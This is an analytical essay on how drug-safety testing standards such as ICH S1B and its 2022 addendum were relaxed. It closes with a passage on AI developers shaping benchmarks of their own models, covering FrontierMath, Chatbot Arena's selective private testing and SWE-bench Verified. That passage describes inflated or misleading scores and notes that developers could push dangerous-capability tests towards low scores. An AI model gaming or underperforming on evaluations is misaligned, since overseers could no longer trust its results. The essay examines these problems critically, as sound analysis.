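Three hand-picked guidelines can't prove that any of these features caused the strictness. E14 followed the withdrawal of several drugs that endangered patients. Withdrawals are very expensive for companies, so the industry may have been unusually willing to accept a demanding test. Regulators' final say over guidelines can't have made E14 strict in 2005, because ICH didn't give them that power until 2012. A better comparison would include guidelines that regulators and companies later relaxed, such as those on testing drugs for cancer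 risk.

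## Which drug-testing standards were weakened?

The best-documented case is S1B, the ICH's 1997 guideline on testing drugs for cancer risk. Regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States had long asked for lifetime studies in two rodent species, usually rats and mice. S1B let companies replace the mouse study with a six-month test in genetically engineered mice, before anyone had shown how well the new test detected carcinogens. Guidelines on the doses in cancer studies (S1C) and on the length of general toxicity studies (S4) also reduced what companies had to do, but there is less evidence that they made testing worse.

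Most of the criticism comes from John Abraham, a sociologist at the University of Sussex, and his co-authors Tim Reed and Rachel Ballinger. In *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, Abraham and Reed argue that regulators and large companies used talk of scientific progress to justify a "lowering and loosening" of toxicology standards in the 1990s.

### Why regulators wanted two species

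Cancer can take decades to appear, so clinical trials are too short to detect the risk, and monitoring after approval finds it too late for patients who are already ill. Regulators therefore rely on lifetime animal studies, in which rats or mice receive the drug for 18–24 months and pathologists then look for tumours. *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world of pharmaceutical carcinogenic risk assessment* (Abraham and Ballinger, 2012) describes these studies as the slowest and most expensive part of drug testing that doesn't involve people.

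Genotoxic carcinogens cause cancer mainly by damaging DNA, and quick, cheap tests on microbes and cells can identify them. Those tests don't detect non-genotoxic carcinogens, which promote tumours in other ways, so the lifetime studies were the main protection against them.

The FDA wanted tests in two species because a substance that causes tumours in both rats and mice probably poses the greatest threat to humans, and a single study can't identify such a substance.

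### How the mouse study became optional

The ICH usually justifies a guideline by pointing to conflicting national rules, but in this case the rules already agreed. The European Medicines Agency's *Note for Guidance on Carcinogenicity* (1998), which contains the text of S1B, confirms that all three regions asked for studies in two species. It cites the cost of the studies and their heavy use of animals as reasons to consider whether one species would be enough. Abraham and Ballinger conclude that the aim was to reduce the standard rather than harmonise it, and the guideline largely supports that conclusion.

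Industry and the European regulators proposed dropping the mouse study altogether. They based their case on six surveys of past results, some by regulators and some by industry bodies. The surveys found very few cases in which mouse tumours had been the only reason for regulatory action on a drug. About twice as many compounds caused tumours only in rats as only in mice. Mice are also prone to liver tumours, which may have little relevance to people.

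These are decent arguments, but "very few" still means some, and the guideline also acknowledges that mouse data may have contributed to other decisions. The consumer group Public Citizen raised this point in its response to the draft, *HRG Comments on Draft Guideline On Testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals* (1996), which listed 65 substances with clear evidence of causing cancer in mice but no comparable evidence in rats. The list drew on surveys of chemicals in general, and nobody knows how many of the 65 cause cancer in humans. Public Citizen wanted companies to run the new tests alongside both lifetime studies until somebody had shown that the new tests predicted cancer better. It also blamed the industry's influence within the ICH for the proposal.

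The FDA refused to drop the mouse, but it accepted a compromise. Companies would do one lifetime study, normally in rats, plus either a lifetime study in a second species or a shorter test, such as one in genetically engineered mice. The engineered mice have a head start towards cancer, so a carcinogen should produce tumours in them within months. Three types mattered most:

- p53 mice lack one of their two copies of a gene that suppresses tumours.
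- rasH2 mice carry extra copies of a human gene involved in cancer.
- Tg.AC mice carry a different cancer gene and respond mainly with skin tumours.

S1B acknowledges how little was known about these tests. One of its notes calls it "critical" to evaluate a new method before using it, and adds that many such evaluations were still under way in 1997. The guideline nevertheless allowed companies to use the methods straight away. In a later notice published by the European Medicines Agency, the ICH said the outcome left the basic strategy of testing in two rodent species more or less intact. The number of species did stay the same, but a six-month test replaced a study that covered most of the animal's life.

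In separate work on the origins of the tests, Abraham and Ballinger attribute the push for engineered mice to scientists at powerful US government institutions as well as to companies. The scientists wanted toxicology to make more use of molecular biology.

### Who ran the validation

The International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), an industry-funded body, organised the main validation programme. It cost about $35 million and involved 55 laboratories. Thirty companies, mostly drug firms, provided the core funding. All nine members of the steering committee came from industry, and some had argued at the ICH for dropping the mouse study. Academic and government scientists advised some of the subcommittees.

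The programme needed a list of true carcinogens to check the new tests against, but it did not consult the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer research body, which had long experience of classifying carcinogens. A leading industry supporter told Abraham and Ballinger that he disagreed with some of IARC's classifications and considered the agency political. People can reasonably disagree about classifications, but here one side of the disagreement chose who would help draw up the list.

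The programme selected 21 compounds, of which six were human carcinogens and 15 were not. Scientists told Abraham and Ballinger that companies mainly wanted to know whether the new tests would raise too many false alarms. A former senior FDA scientist said regulators would have picked different compounds, but the agency went along with the selection.

### What 21 compounds could show

The calculation behind the rule of three also works for sensitivity. If a test detects all of $n$ carcinogens, the lowest sensitivity consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is $0.05^{1/n}$. With six carcinogens, that is about 0.61, so a new test that detected all six might still have missed up to 39% of carcinogens in general. With 15 harmless compounds, the same formula gives about 0.82, so a test that correctly cleared all 15 might still have had a false-alarm rate of up to about 18%. The programme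 could therefore measure false alarms, which worried companies, more precisely than missed carcinogens, which endanger patients.

Swapping the two numbers would have reversed this at roughly the same cost. To support a sensitivity above 90%, the programme would have needed to test 29 carcinogens and miss none. Finding that many suitable carcinogens may have been hard, but the programme chose to use six.

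### The results

The tests fell far short of a perfect score. Laboratories tested some compounds in several types of mouse, for a total of 32 tests of the six carcinogens.

| Result for a human carcinogen | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 17 | 53% |
| Missed | 9 | 28% |
| Equivocal | 6 | 19% |

Without the equivocal results, the tests detected 17 of 26, or 65%. Both figures are rough because they pool different kinds of mice and the same six compounds recur throughout. The tests did much better on compounds that don't cause cancer in humans, correctly clearing 82% of those that cause it in rodents and 100% of those that don't.

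Many people in the companies and agencies involved found these results reassuring. Britain's expert Committee on Carcinogenicity did not, and concluded that none of the engineered mice could replace the lifetime mouse study. Scientific advisers to the US National Toxicology Program similarly recommended the new tests as a complement to the traditional two-year study, according to The Rose Sheet's *Transgenic Mouse Model Can Complement Carcinogenicity Testing, NTP Says*. In *The utility of genetically modified mouse assays for identifying human carcinogens*, MacDonald, French and colleagues (2004) valued the programme's data but still saw open questions about the method and how to interpret results. The European and American drug regulators continued to accept the tests.

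### The better evidence for S1B

The 53% figure covers only the engineered mice, but S1B also requires a lifetime study, normally in rats. The fairest test of the guideline therefore combines both studies, and its defenders have much better evidence for the combination.

In *Transgenic Mouse Models* (2002), Pritchard, French and colleagues collected published results for 99 chemicals and compared several testing strategies with the official judgments of IARC and the National Toxicology Program on which chemicals cause cancer in humans. They worked at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, a government laboratory that had helped to develop transgenic mouse tests.

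| Strategy | Correct verdicts | Known or suspected carcinogens missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime studies in rats and mice | 69% | 0 | 18 of 58 chemicals |
| Rats, plus p53 or Tg.AC mice | 84% | 0 | 9 of 57 |
| Rats, plus p53 or rasH2 mice | 85% | 0 | 8 of 52 |
| Rats, plus genotoxicity tests | 67% | 0 | 22 of 66 |

In the strategies with engineered mice, genotoxic chemicals were tested in p53 mice and the rest in the other type. In these data, the kind of combination S1B allows detected as much as the old one and raised about half as many false alarms. Tests in engineered mice alone missed several carcinogens. For example, tests in rasH2 mice gave only equivocal results for cyclosporin A and melphalan, two medicines that can cause cancer.

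This is a strong point in favour of S1B, but I-for-one-style confidence in it would be premature for two reasons.

Pritchard and colleagues acknowledge that the official verdicts rest largely on animal data, particularly the traditional rodent studies. A chemical that causes tumours only in mice may never have been classified as a human carcinogen, so failing to detect it wouldn't count as an error.

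The comparison also doesn't show that the engineered mice detect anything extra, because rat studies plus cheap genotoxicity tests missed nothing either. A mouse test that never flagged any chemical would have cut the false alarms at least as much. The table overstates the improvement a little, because the strategies cover different sets of chemicals. Among chemicals tested in both kinds of mice, switching to the engineered mice removed a net four positive results. One of the four was methylphenidate, a drug for attention disorders, which had caused liver tumours in ordinary mice.

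### How companies used the new tests

By 2003 a quarter of the mouse studies that companies proposed to the FDA used engineered mice. The animals cost about ten times as much as ordinary mice, but studies needed fewer of them and took less time, saving roughly $750,000 per drug. If the shorter test brought a best-selling drug to market a year earlier, the extra year of patent protection could be worth a billion dollars.

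A pathologist at an American drug company told Abraham and Ballinger that such savings might matter less than "getting the type of results you want, and getting them when you want". Under S1B, companies chose which test to use and were asked to justify their choice. The tests differed greatly in how often they flagged a drug as potentially harmful.

Of the drugs that companies submitted to the FDA with Tg.AC test results, 60% tested positive, often when the rat study was negative. Companies rarely chose the test. They argued that grooming and wounds could cause the skin tumours, and its use was also limited because regulators considered it suitable only for drugs applied to the skin. Companies came to favour the p53 test. By the mid-2000s, all five drugs submitted to the European regulator with p53 results had tested negative, as had 16 of the 17 submitted to the FDA.

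Most of those 16 drugs had tested positive both for genotoxicity and in the lifetime rat study. Either many of the rat results were false positives or the p53 mouse test was missing carcinogens, and the results alone aren't enough to tell which. But p53 mice are supposed to be good at detecting genotoxic carcinogens. An FDA regulator told Abraham and Ballinger that regulators had begun to call the test "not sensitive enough".

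Some in industry wanted to go further. In 2004 the chair of the validation programme's steering committee proposed a core set of cancer tests with no lifetime rodent study unless the other results were inconclusive.

### Regulators take back some control

From the mid-2000s, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency recommended 25 animals of each sex in each dose group instead of 15. (Lifetime studies use about 50.) Scientists also proposed extending the p53 test from six months to nine.

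A study's chance of detecting a drug's harm depends heavily on group size. Suppose a drug gives 20% of treated mice a tumour that no untreated mice develop. The table shows how many treated mice must have the tumour for a statistically significant result (a one-sided Fisher's exact test at the 5% level, with equal groups), and how often a study would reach that number.

| Mice per group | Tumours needed | Chance of detecting the drug |
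|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 35% |
| 25 | 5 | 58% |
| 50 | 5 | 98% |

Small groups seemed acceptable because engineered mice should develop more tumours than ordinary ones. The calculation shows how much the case for small groups depends on that assumption. In 2002, Pritchard and colleagues had already suggested larger groups and longer studies.

Current practice looks better than practice in the early years of S1B. *Assessment of the Carcinogenic Potential of Pretomanid in Transgenic Tg.rasH2 Mice*, a study of a tuberculosis drug, used 25 mice of each sex per group, and an FDA committee reviewed the plan in advance. *Comprehensive genotoxicity and carcinogenicity assessment of molnupiravir* cites a survey of 53 drugs in which rasH2 mice were about as sensitive to genotoxic carcinogens as the two-year studies were. This evidence is useful, but the two-year studies mattered most for non-genotoxic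 carcinogens. The two-year rat study also remained part of the usual package until a 2022 addendum to S1B allowed companies to argue that some drugs don't need it, as *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* explains.

### Capture or learning?

Abraham and Ballinger interpret this as regulatory capture followed by a "regulatory resurgence". They argue that regulators let industry control the validation and tightened the rules only when the string of negative p53 results threatened the regulators' scientific reputation. They consider the FDA less captured than its European counterpart because it had insisted on keeping a second species.

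Officials and companies instead tend to describe a "learning regulator" that adopts a promising method, watches how it performs and corrects it. Abraham and Ballinger reply that there were warning signs from the start. Scientists outside the ICH had objected to the lack of validation in the 1990s, and the programme's own results showed the poor detection rate years before regulators acted.

That reply is persuasive about 1997, because a regulator that wants to know whether a test works would normally find out before relying on it. It is less persuasive about later years. The validation results came out around 2001, and the analysis by Pritchard and colleagues gave regulators some reason to think the rat study would catch what the mice missed. The p53 record took several more years to build up. Capture could explain a delay that long, but so could ordinary caution and slow committees.

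The evidence has other limits. Abraham and Ballinger interviewed 53 of the 93 people they approached, of whom 15 worked in industry and only nine were government regulators. The interviews are informative about who did what, but claims about motives often rest on one or two anonymous people. It is also hard to say what regulators could have done after 1997 that would have been evidence against the theory, since leniency counts as capture and later strictness counts as the resurgence that follows capture.

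Whichever theory is right, the ICH admitted the new tests before companies designed and ran the validation. With the cheaper method for E14, companies ran the trial before the ICH changed the rule.

S1B was probably a weaker standard than the one it replaced, at least while companies relied on small p53 studies. It is much less clear whether a rat study plus a larger rasH2 study is weaker.

### S1C: lower doses

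Animal cancer studies use high doses because a few hundred animals would rarely reveal a small risk at a normal dose. The FDA traditionally accepted only the maximum tolerated dose, the highest that animals can take throughout the study with minimal signs of toxicity. Europe and Japan also accepted a dose more than 100 times the human dose, relative to body weight.

S1C (1994) gave companies several options. The most important new one was to stop at a dose that gives the animals 25 times the human exposure, measured by the amount of drug in the blood over time. ICH's *Dose Selection for Carcinogenicity Studies of Pharmaceuticals* (2008), the current version, concedes there is "no validated scientific basis" for using such comparisons to assess cancer risk, and calls the ratio of 25 "pragmatic".

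Some data supported the limit of 25. The working group looked at drugs that IARC had classed as known or probable human carcinogens and that had also caused tumours in rats. Phenacetin, an old painkiller, needed an exposure ratio of at least 15 to cause tumours in rats. For most of the 14 drugs, the group lacked blood measurements and compared doses by body surface area instead, which suggested that a ratio of 10 would be enough, so a limit of 25 left a margin. But the group reviewed only a small set of drugs already known to cause tumours in rats, so the analysis couldn't reveal carcinogens that show up only at higher doses.

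About a quarter of the compounds in the FDA's database had reached 25 times human exposure at the maximum tolerated dose. For drugs like these, American companies could now use a lower dose. Abraham and Reed (2003), in *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines*, suggest that the ICH may have been turning past permissive practices into new scientific standards. That fits the American side of S1C but fits Europe and Japan less well. By the guideline's own conversion, 25 times the exposure equals about 150 times the dose by body weight in rats, more than the 100 times those regions had accepted.

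In a 1997 addition, the ICH relaxed testing less than it had considered, because of data from regulators. It wanted to cap doses for drugs of low toxicity and considered a limit of 1,000 mg per kilogram of body weight per day. About 20 of the nearly 900 cancer studies in the FDA's files had used doses that high. Seven of those had found tumours only at or above 1,000 mg, and some of the cases had led to regulatory action. The ICH set the limit at 1,500 mg.

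In 2008, the ICH made a change that is harder to defend, extending the 25-fold option to genotoxic drugs without further public consultation. FDA's *Guideline on Dose Selection for Carcinogenicity Studies of Pharmaceuticals* (1995) had limited the option to non-genotoxic drugs, on the grounds that these may have a threshold below which they are harmless. A genotoxic drug may have no such threshold. The ICH's revision history mentions the benefit to animals, which suffer less at lower doses, but no new evidence on detection.

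### S4: shorter toxicity studies

S4 covers chronic toxicity studies, which look for any kind of damage from long-term use. In 1991, the regions agreed that these studies should last six months in rodents, according to ICH (1999). They disagreed about whether studies in other animals should last six or 12 months.

Regulators compared the results of past studies. ICH's *Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* reports that in a number of cases, harm had appeared by 12 months but not by six. The regulators concluded that a nine-month study "would, or could" have detected these effects, but they could not agree on how much the effects mattered for patients. They settled on nine months as the general standard, described 12-month studies as usually unnecessary, and let the EU continue accepting six-month studies.

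Nine-month studies were a reasonable compromise if they would have caught the late effects, but the claim is only that they "could have". The European exception is odder, because the comparison had found effects that six-month studies missed. S4 preserved an existing weakness in Europe. Only regulators that had asked for 12 months lowered their standard, and the unresolved argument about relevance makes it hard to tell by how much.

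### Has the weakening harmed anyone?

Abraham and Ballinger argue that the ICH may have broken its promise not to compromise safety. This is a claim about risk. Neither they nor anyone else in this debate has identified a patient who developed cancer because S1B let a company skip the lifetime mouse study. The changes also had benefits. With 15 animals of each sex per group, a mouse study with a control group and three dose groups uses 120 mice instead of 400, and fewer false alarms mean fewer useful drugs lost.

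The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, though. If a drug raised the risk of a common cancer by a few per cent, the extra cases would appear perhaps 20 years after patients took it, among a much larger number that would have occurred anyway. Doctors would have little reason to suspect the drug, and no one would have run the lifetime study that might have warned them.

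## What happened when regulators tested a relaxation before adopting it?

In 2022 the ICH adopted S1B(R1), an addendum to S1B that lets companies skip the two-year rat study for some drugs. Before that, regulators spent years checking whether companies could predict the rat results. Most predictions that a drug would cause no tumours were correct. In one case, however, the company and every regulator that reviewed the drug expected no tumours, but the rats developed uterine cancer at only about twice the human exposure. The addendum lists the warning sign they had overlooked.

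### An industry analysis of old results

*ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments* (Vahle, Dybowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that a two-year rat study uses 500 to 700 animals and takes up to four years to plan, run and report. Companies also run a six-month rat study of general toxicity. In 2011, researchers from 13 companies pooled data on 182 drugs to see whether this shorter study could replace the two-year one. They looked for worrying tissue changes in the six-month study, damage to DNA, and disturbed hormones. EMA's *ICH guideline S1* (2016) reports that the absence of all three warning signs predicted a tumour-free two-year study with 82% accuracy, and that this prediction could apply to 30–40% of drugs.

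The other 18% of these apparently clean drugs did cause tumours in rats. The industry analysts judged those tumours questionably relevant to people, but they already knew the results, and it's much easier to explain a tumour away than to predict which tumours won't matter.

The regulators asked whether the way each drug works in the body could explain the missed tumours. The EU's representatives found that it could for most of the drugs that had caused tumours. The FDA and the Japanese industry association then analysed about 100 more drugs between them and got similar results. All these analyses used finished studies, so they couldn't show whether a company would judge correctly before it knew the result, or whether regulators would agree with its judgement.

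### How the prospective study worked

FDA (2013) asked for public comments on a plan to find out, and the study began that August. It had five steps:

1. A company wrote down whether it expected tumours in the two-year rat study, and in which organs. It put the drug in one of four risk categories and said whether the rat study was worth doing.
2. One regulator removed the names of the company and the drug and passed the document to the others. Each regulator reviewed it independently, using staff who weren't the main reviewers of the drug's real application.
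3. The company ran the full rat study whatever anyone had predicted.
4. Regulators classed the rat results as positive, negative or equivocal without seeing the prediction.
5. They compared the two. The protocol put the most weight on errors that could affect human safety.

The third step was essential because if regulators had granted waivers during the study, the drugs that everyone considered safe would have had no rat results, and nobody would have discovered a mistake about them.

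Recording predictions before results is a procedural protection, meaning a rule about how a standard is drafted, validated or adopted that limits an interested party's influence over it. A company can't see the tumours and then claim it had expected them. The rule binds regulators too, since their agreement or disagreement is also on record.

### Categories, submissions and agreement

Twenty-five companies submitted 49 predictions by the end of 2017. The regulators excluded one because it contained early data from the rat study, and companies could not supply the rat reports for three others. That left 45 drugs from 22 companies. The table uses the counts in the regulators' published analysis, *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study*. It counts a drug under 3a or 3b in the regulators' column if at least one regulator agreed with the company on that category.

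| Category | Companies | Regulators | Rats: tumours | Rats: no tumours | Rats: equivocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very likely to cause cancer in people; rat study adds nothing | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2: uncertain; rat study needed | 11 | 18 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 3a: tumours likely in rats, by a mechanism that doesn't apply to people; rat study adds nothing | 14 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 3b: tumours unlikely in rats or people; rat study adds nothing | 17 | 12 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

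(The rat results follow the regulators' categories.)

Companies placed 31 of the 45 drugs in category 3a or 3b. At least one regulator agreed with the company on 24 of those drugs (77%), but all of them agreed on only 12 (39%). For the seven drugs where no regulator agreed, all of them wanted the rat study.

Across all four categories, the regulators agreed with each other on 28 of the 45 drugs (62%), and on 21 (47%) they also agreed with the company. These figures may be slightly too high, because the regulators recorded a single joint category for the first eight drugs even when they had not all agreed. Health Canada and Swissmedic joined late, so for some drugs agreement means agreement among three regulators instead of five.

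Some of the disagreement came from incomplete submissions. After the first 25 submissions, ICH (2016) reported that the regulators had fully accepted only six of 16 proposals for category 3a or 3b. Companies had often left out data on how people break the drug down, or had not explained odd findings in the six-month study. The ICH then allowed regulators to ask a company once for missing information.

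### The predictions that were wrong

Predictions that a drug would cause no tumours were fairly accurate, but of the 12 drugs in category 3a, which were predicted to cause tumours, only four clearly did. The errors that matter are failures to predict tumours, because a predicted tumour that never appears does no harm.

| Drug for | Prediction | What the rats developed | Regulators' view afterwards |
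|---|---|---|---|
| Heart muscle disease and irregular heartbeat | No tumours; all regulators agreed | Uterine cancer at about twice the human exposure | The finding contradicted the low-risk assessment |
| Insomnia | Liver and thyroid tumours; all agreed they wouldn't matter for people | Leukaemia, and a different type of thyroid tumour, at 66 and 72 times the human exposure | Risk to people still low |
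| Advanced prostate cancer | Tumours in several organs, irrelevant to these patients; regulators split | Some of those, plus unexpected tumours of the thymus and mammary gland | Some thought category 2 would have been better |
| Nerve pain | No tumours; no regulator agreed | Possible bladder tumours | Equivocal, though the company itself called the result positive |

Five other drugs in categories 3a and 3b had equivocal results involving tumours that nobody had predicted. The companies called all five studies negative.

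The heart drug is the most serious case. In the six-month study, the rats' uteruses were markedly heavier, with abnormal contents and some widening visible under the microscope. Neither the company nor the regulators recognised this as a risk factor for cancer. With a waiver, the company would have skipped the study that found the tumours.

That is one serious miss among the 12 drugs that every regulator would have excused, or about 8%. Let $p$ be the chance that such a drug hides a finding of this kind. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which one miss or fewer in 12 would happen only 5% of the time:

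$$(1-p)^{12} + 12p(1-p)^{11} = 0.05$$

This gives a $p$ of about 34%. The true rate is probably much lower now that regulators know about this warning sign, but 12 drugs are too few to show this.

### How the results changed the guideline

In *Testing for Carcinogenicity of Pharmaceuticals* (2022), which contains the addendum, ICH asks companies to weigh six kinds of evidence together, which it calls a weight-of-evidence assessment.

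- What the drug acts on in the body, and whether that has any link to cancer. Results for similar drugs count here.
- Whether the drug also acts on things it isn't meant to.
- Tissue changes in the toxicity studies, especially the six-month rat study.
- Signs that the drug disturbs hormones.
- Damage to DNA.
- Effects on the immune system, which can normally help to suppress some cancers.

The 2011 analysis used only three of these. The protocol already mentioned the weight of hormone-producing organs as possible evidence of disturbed hormones. The addendum adds the reproductive organs, and says that a meaningful change in their weight may point to a cancer risk unless the company investigates and shows otherwise, even if nobody has measured a change in hormone levels. It would now be much harder to get a waiver for the heart drug.

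A drug still needs the rat study if its cancer risk to people remains uncertain. Typical reasons for uncertainty are unexplained tissue growth, a poorly understood target, or signs of disturbed hormones that the company can't explain. The easiest drugs to exempt are those that act on a viral target with no equivalent in mammals, particularly if similar drugs caused no tumours in rat studies.

The first drug of its kind can also qualify to skip the cancer study, but it needs additional evidence. Of the 12 such drugs in the regulators' evaluation, only two would have been excused by every regulator. One was an asthma drug that caused no abnormal growth in rats at 54 times the human exposure. Mice bred without the drug's target had also stayed healthy for a year. A drug that is clearly likely to cause cancer in people can skip the cancer study too, because the result would add nothing to the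 warning on its label.

The addendum still generally recommends a mouse study, preferably the six-month test in engineered mice rather than the two-year study in ordinary ones. So a drug can now reach the market without any lifetime rodent study. The prospective study didn't test how well the mouse study compensates for a missing rat study, and the regulators' paper gives no mouse result for the heart drug.

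The addendum also relaxed the dose rules for rasH2 mice, but for this change the ICH relied only on old results. Companies may now stop at a dose that gives the mice 50 times the human exposure. In a survey of 53 drugs, all the drug-related tumours had appeared within that limit. Three of the survey's six authors were industry members of the working group.

### Where the regulators and the companies differ

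The regulators published their analysis in April 2024, and the industry members of the working group published their own commentary a month later. Both groups support the new approach but disagree about some of the evidence.

The clearest difference concerns organ weights. The regulators think that heavier reproductive organs may be a risk factor even if the tissue looks normal under a microscope. Vahle and colleagues warn against reading too much into a weight change without supporting findings, because some rats are already losing fertility with age during a six-month study. That is a fair point about false alarms, but it wouldn't apply to the heart drug, because its six-month study did have supporting findings.

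Regulators and industry members also differ on drugs that affect the immune system. Both accept that rat studies provide little information about the cancer risk from broadly suppressing it. The industry members consider the rat study generally unnecessary whenever an immune effect is the only concern. The regulators were more cautious about drugs with narrower effects, and wanted the rat study for one inflammatory disease drug, partly because the company had proposed no other way to assess the risk.

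The regulators conclude that predictions of tumours deserve more caution than predictions of none, and want to monitor how often agencies agree. The companies worry more about delay. Any regulator can still insist on the rat study, so a company that wants to sell a drug worldwide needs all of them to agree to skip it. Vahle and colleagues suggest reviews of three to four months. They also expect the approach to spread, partly because companies had little reason to investigate warning signs thoroughly when they had to run the rat study anyway.

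The cited advantages of skipping the study include avoiding equivocal results and tumours that later turn out not to matter. This is a benefit, but a company that skips the study also avoids finding tumours that do matter.

### How good was the test?

The regulators estimate that companies could skip about 27% of two-year rat studies, based on 12 unanimous cases out of 45. One of the 12 is the heart drug, and without it the figure is 24%. The companies also chose which drugs to submit, and the ICH had particularly encouraged categories 3a and 3b, so the share among all new drugs could be lower, as the regulators acknowledge. Self-selection is less of a problem for the error rate, because companies will presumably request real waivers only for drugs they are confident about. But the results would still look better than they should if companies held back drugs they secretly worried about.

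Companies wrote 60% of the predictions between the 13th and 18th months of the rat study, when the people looking after the animals could already have noticed lumps or early deaths. The rules banned the use of any early results, but regulators would have struggled to detect an informal hint. In 2016 the ICH moved the deadline from 18 months to 14. A deadline before the first dose would have been better, though it would probably have reduced the number of submissions.

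The published protocol set no number of serious misses at which the proposal would fail. The full working group, including its industry members, discussed anonymised results at various points and decided what would count as success. In the E14 study, by contrast, the researchers fixed the pass criteria beforehand.

The regulators also judged their own earlier decisions. The same ten people wrote the 2024 analysis and the study's last progress report, *The ICH S1 Regulatory Testing Paradigm of Carcinogenicity in rats* (van der Laan, Bourcier and colleagues, 2021). But the 2024 analysis describes nearly every drug and explains where the regulators disagreed, so outsiders can check much of the reasoning. It was published 20 months after the ICH adopted the addendum and would have been more useful before then.

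*Prediction of the Carcinogenic Potential of Human Pharmaceuticals* (2016) notes considerable scientific doubt about the rat study used as the benchmark, which may flag too many drugs because the animals receive high doses for so long. The prospective study had no independent measure of which drugs cause cancer in people, so it could show only how well people predict rat tumours and agree on what those tumours mean.

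The process took 11 years from the industry analysis to the addendum. Some of that was unavoidable, because each rat study takes two years plus the time to examine the tissue. But few companies volunteered at first. By late 2015, companies had sent the FDA plans for two-year rat studies on about three times as many drugs as they had sent regulators predictions for, and the ICH extended the collection period by two years. The delay required more money and more animals, but the rat study continued to protect patients. After 1997, by contrast, companies could use the engineered mice while an industry-run programme was still finding out how many carcinogens the mouse tests missed.

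## What happened when AI developers shaped the tests of their own models?

No AI test has a record of predictions written down in advance and checked against results, as the rat study does. The evidence is a handful of cases since 2024. In some, a developer's influence led to misleading scores or looser rules, while in others a developer repaired a bad test or held back its own model.

Three of the cases concern benchmarks of general ability, where developers want high scores to attract customers. These cases are still relevant to dangerous-capability evaluations, where a developer could use the same influence to get a low score.

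### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and reported that it scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored under 2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, according to Fortune (2025).

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to a planned held-out set of 50. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before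 the o3 launch.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know any of this. The contract would have let Epoch AI tell them an AI company was paying. Epoch AI later apologised for its lack of openness.

Of the seven decisions in a standard, OpenAI influenced how the result could be validated and who ran the test here. It held most of the answers and produced the headline score. Nothing shows that it trained o3 on the problems. But its promise not to was only verbal, according to an Epoch AI director's reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The held-out set wasn't ready. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI's lead mathematician said he believed the score but that his group couldn't vouch for it yet.

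Epoch AI then promised to tell contributors and the public about funding and access from the outset, including for a harder set of problems that OpenAI had also commissioned. In April 2025 it tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%, lower than the score in OpenAI's demonstration. The gap may be due more to elicitation than to leaked answers. OpenAI may have given the model more computing time and better tools, the two tests used different versions of the problem set, and the released model differed from the one in the demonstration.

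The held-out set is a real improvement, though a limited one. OpenAI still receives the 50 problem statements, so its staff could in principle solve them. Fifty problems are also too few to expose moderate cheating. If a model's true score is $p$, the standard error of the difference between its scores on the 250 known problems and the 50 held-out ones is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{250}+\frac{1}{50}\right)}$$

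For a $p$ of 25%, this is 6.7 percentage points, so a gap of up to about 13 points could be chance. If a third of a model's score came from leaked answers, the effect might well go unnoticed.

### Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that developers often advertise.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. (Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the same leaderboard.)

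Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. If all 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release correct this error, but they don't remove the advantage a developer gains by tuning its model to voters' tastes. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on Arena data, its win rate on an automated imitation of the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

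The site's operators disputed parts of the study and replied that any developer could test privately. That is a fair answer to the charge of favouritism, but the published scores were still selective. The developers influenced which results reached the public, although they had not written the Arena's rules. They could do so because a leaderboard needs to include the best-known models.

In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had adapted for conversation reached second place in the Arena. The publicly downloadable version ranked far lower. The Arena's operators said that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they tightened it. They have since turned the Arena into a company that also sells evaluations to developers, so they may be under more pressure to please those developers.

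### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped improve SWE-bench, a test in which a model must fix real bugs in open-source software. A fix counts as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. In 2024, OpenAI paid 93 programmers to check 1,699 of the tasks. They rejected 68%, mostly because the task was too vague or the automated tests would have failed a correct solution. OpenAI and the original researchers published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

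GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, scored 33% on the new version of SWE-bench, up from 16% on the old one. A higher score is good advertising, but OpenAI also wanted accuracy because its own risk assessments used SWE-bench to judge how well a model could work alone. The faulty tasks had made models look less capable than they were. OpenAI's changes to the test method and the validation made the test more likely to detect a capability. Every developer's models benefited, and outsiders could inspect the tasks.

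In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had little further value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automated tests that OpenAI audited still rejected correct solutions, so the first check had missed many faults. A company could benefit from retiring a benchmark on which its rivals do well, but the 500 tasks are public, so anyone who doubts OpenAI's reasons can examine them. Publishing the tasks also let them leak into training data.

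### Rules that loosen when a rival is careless

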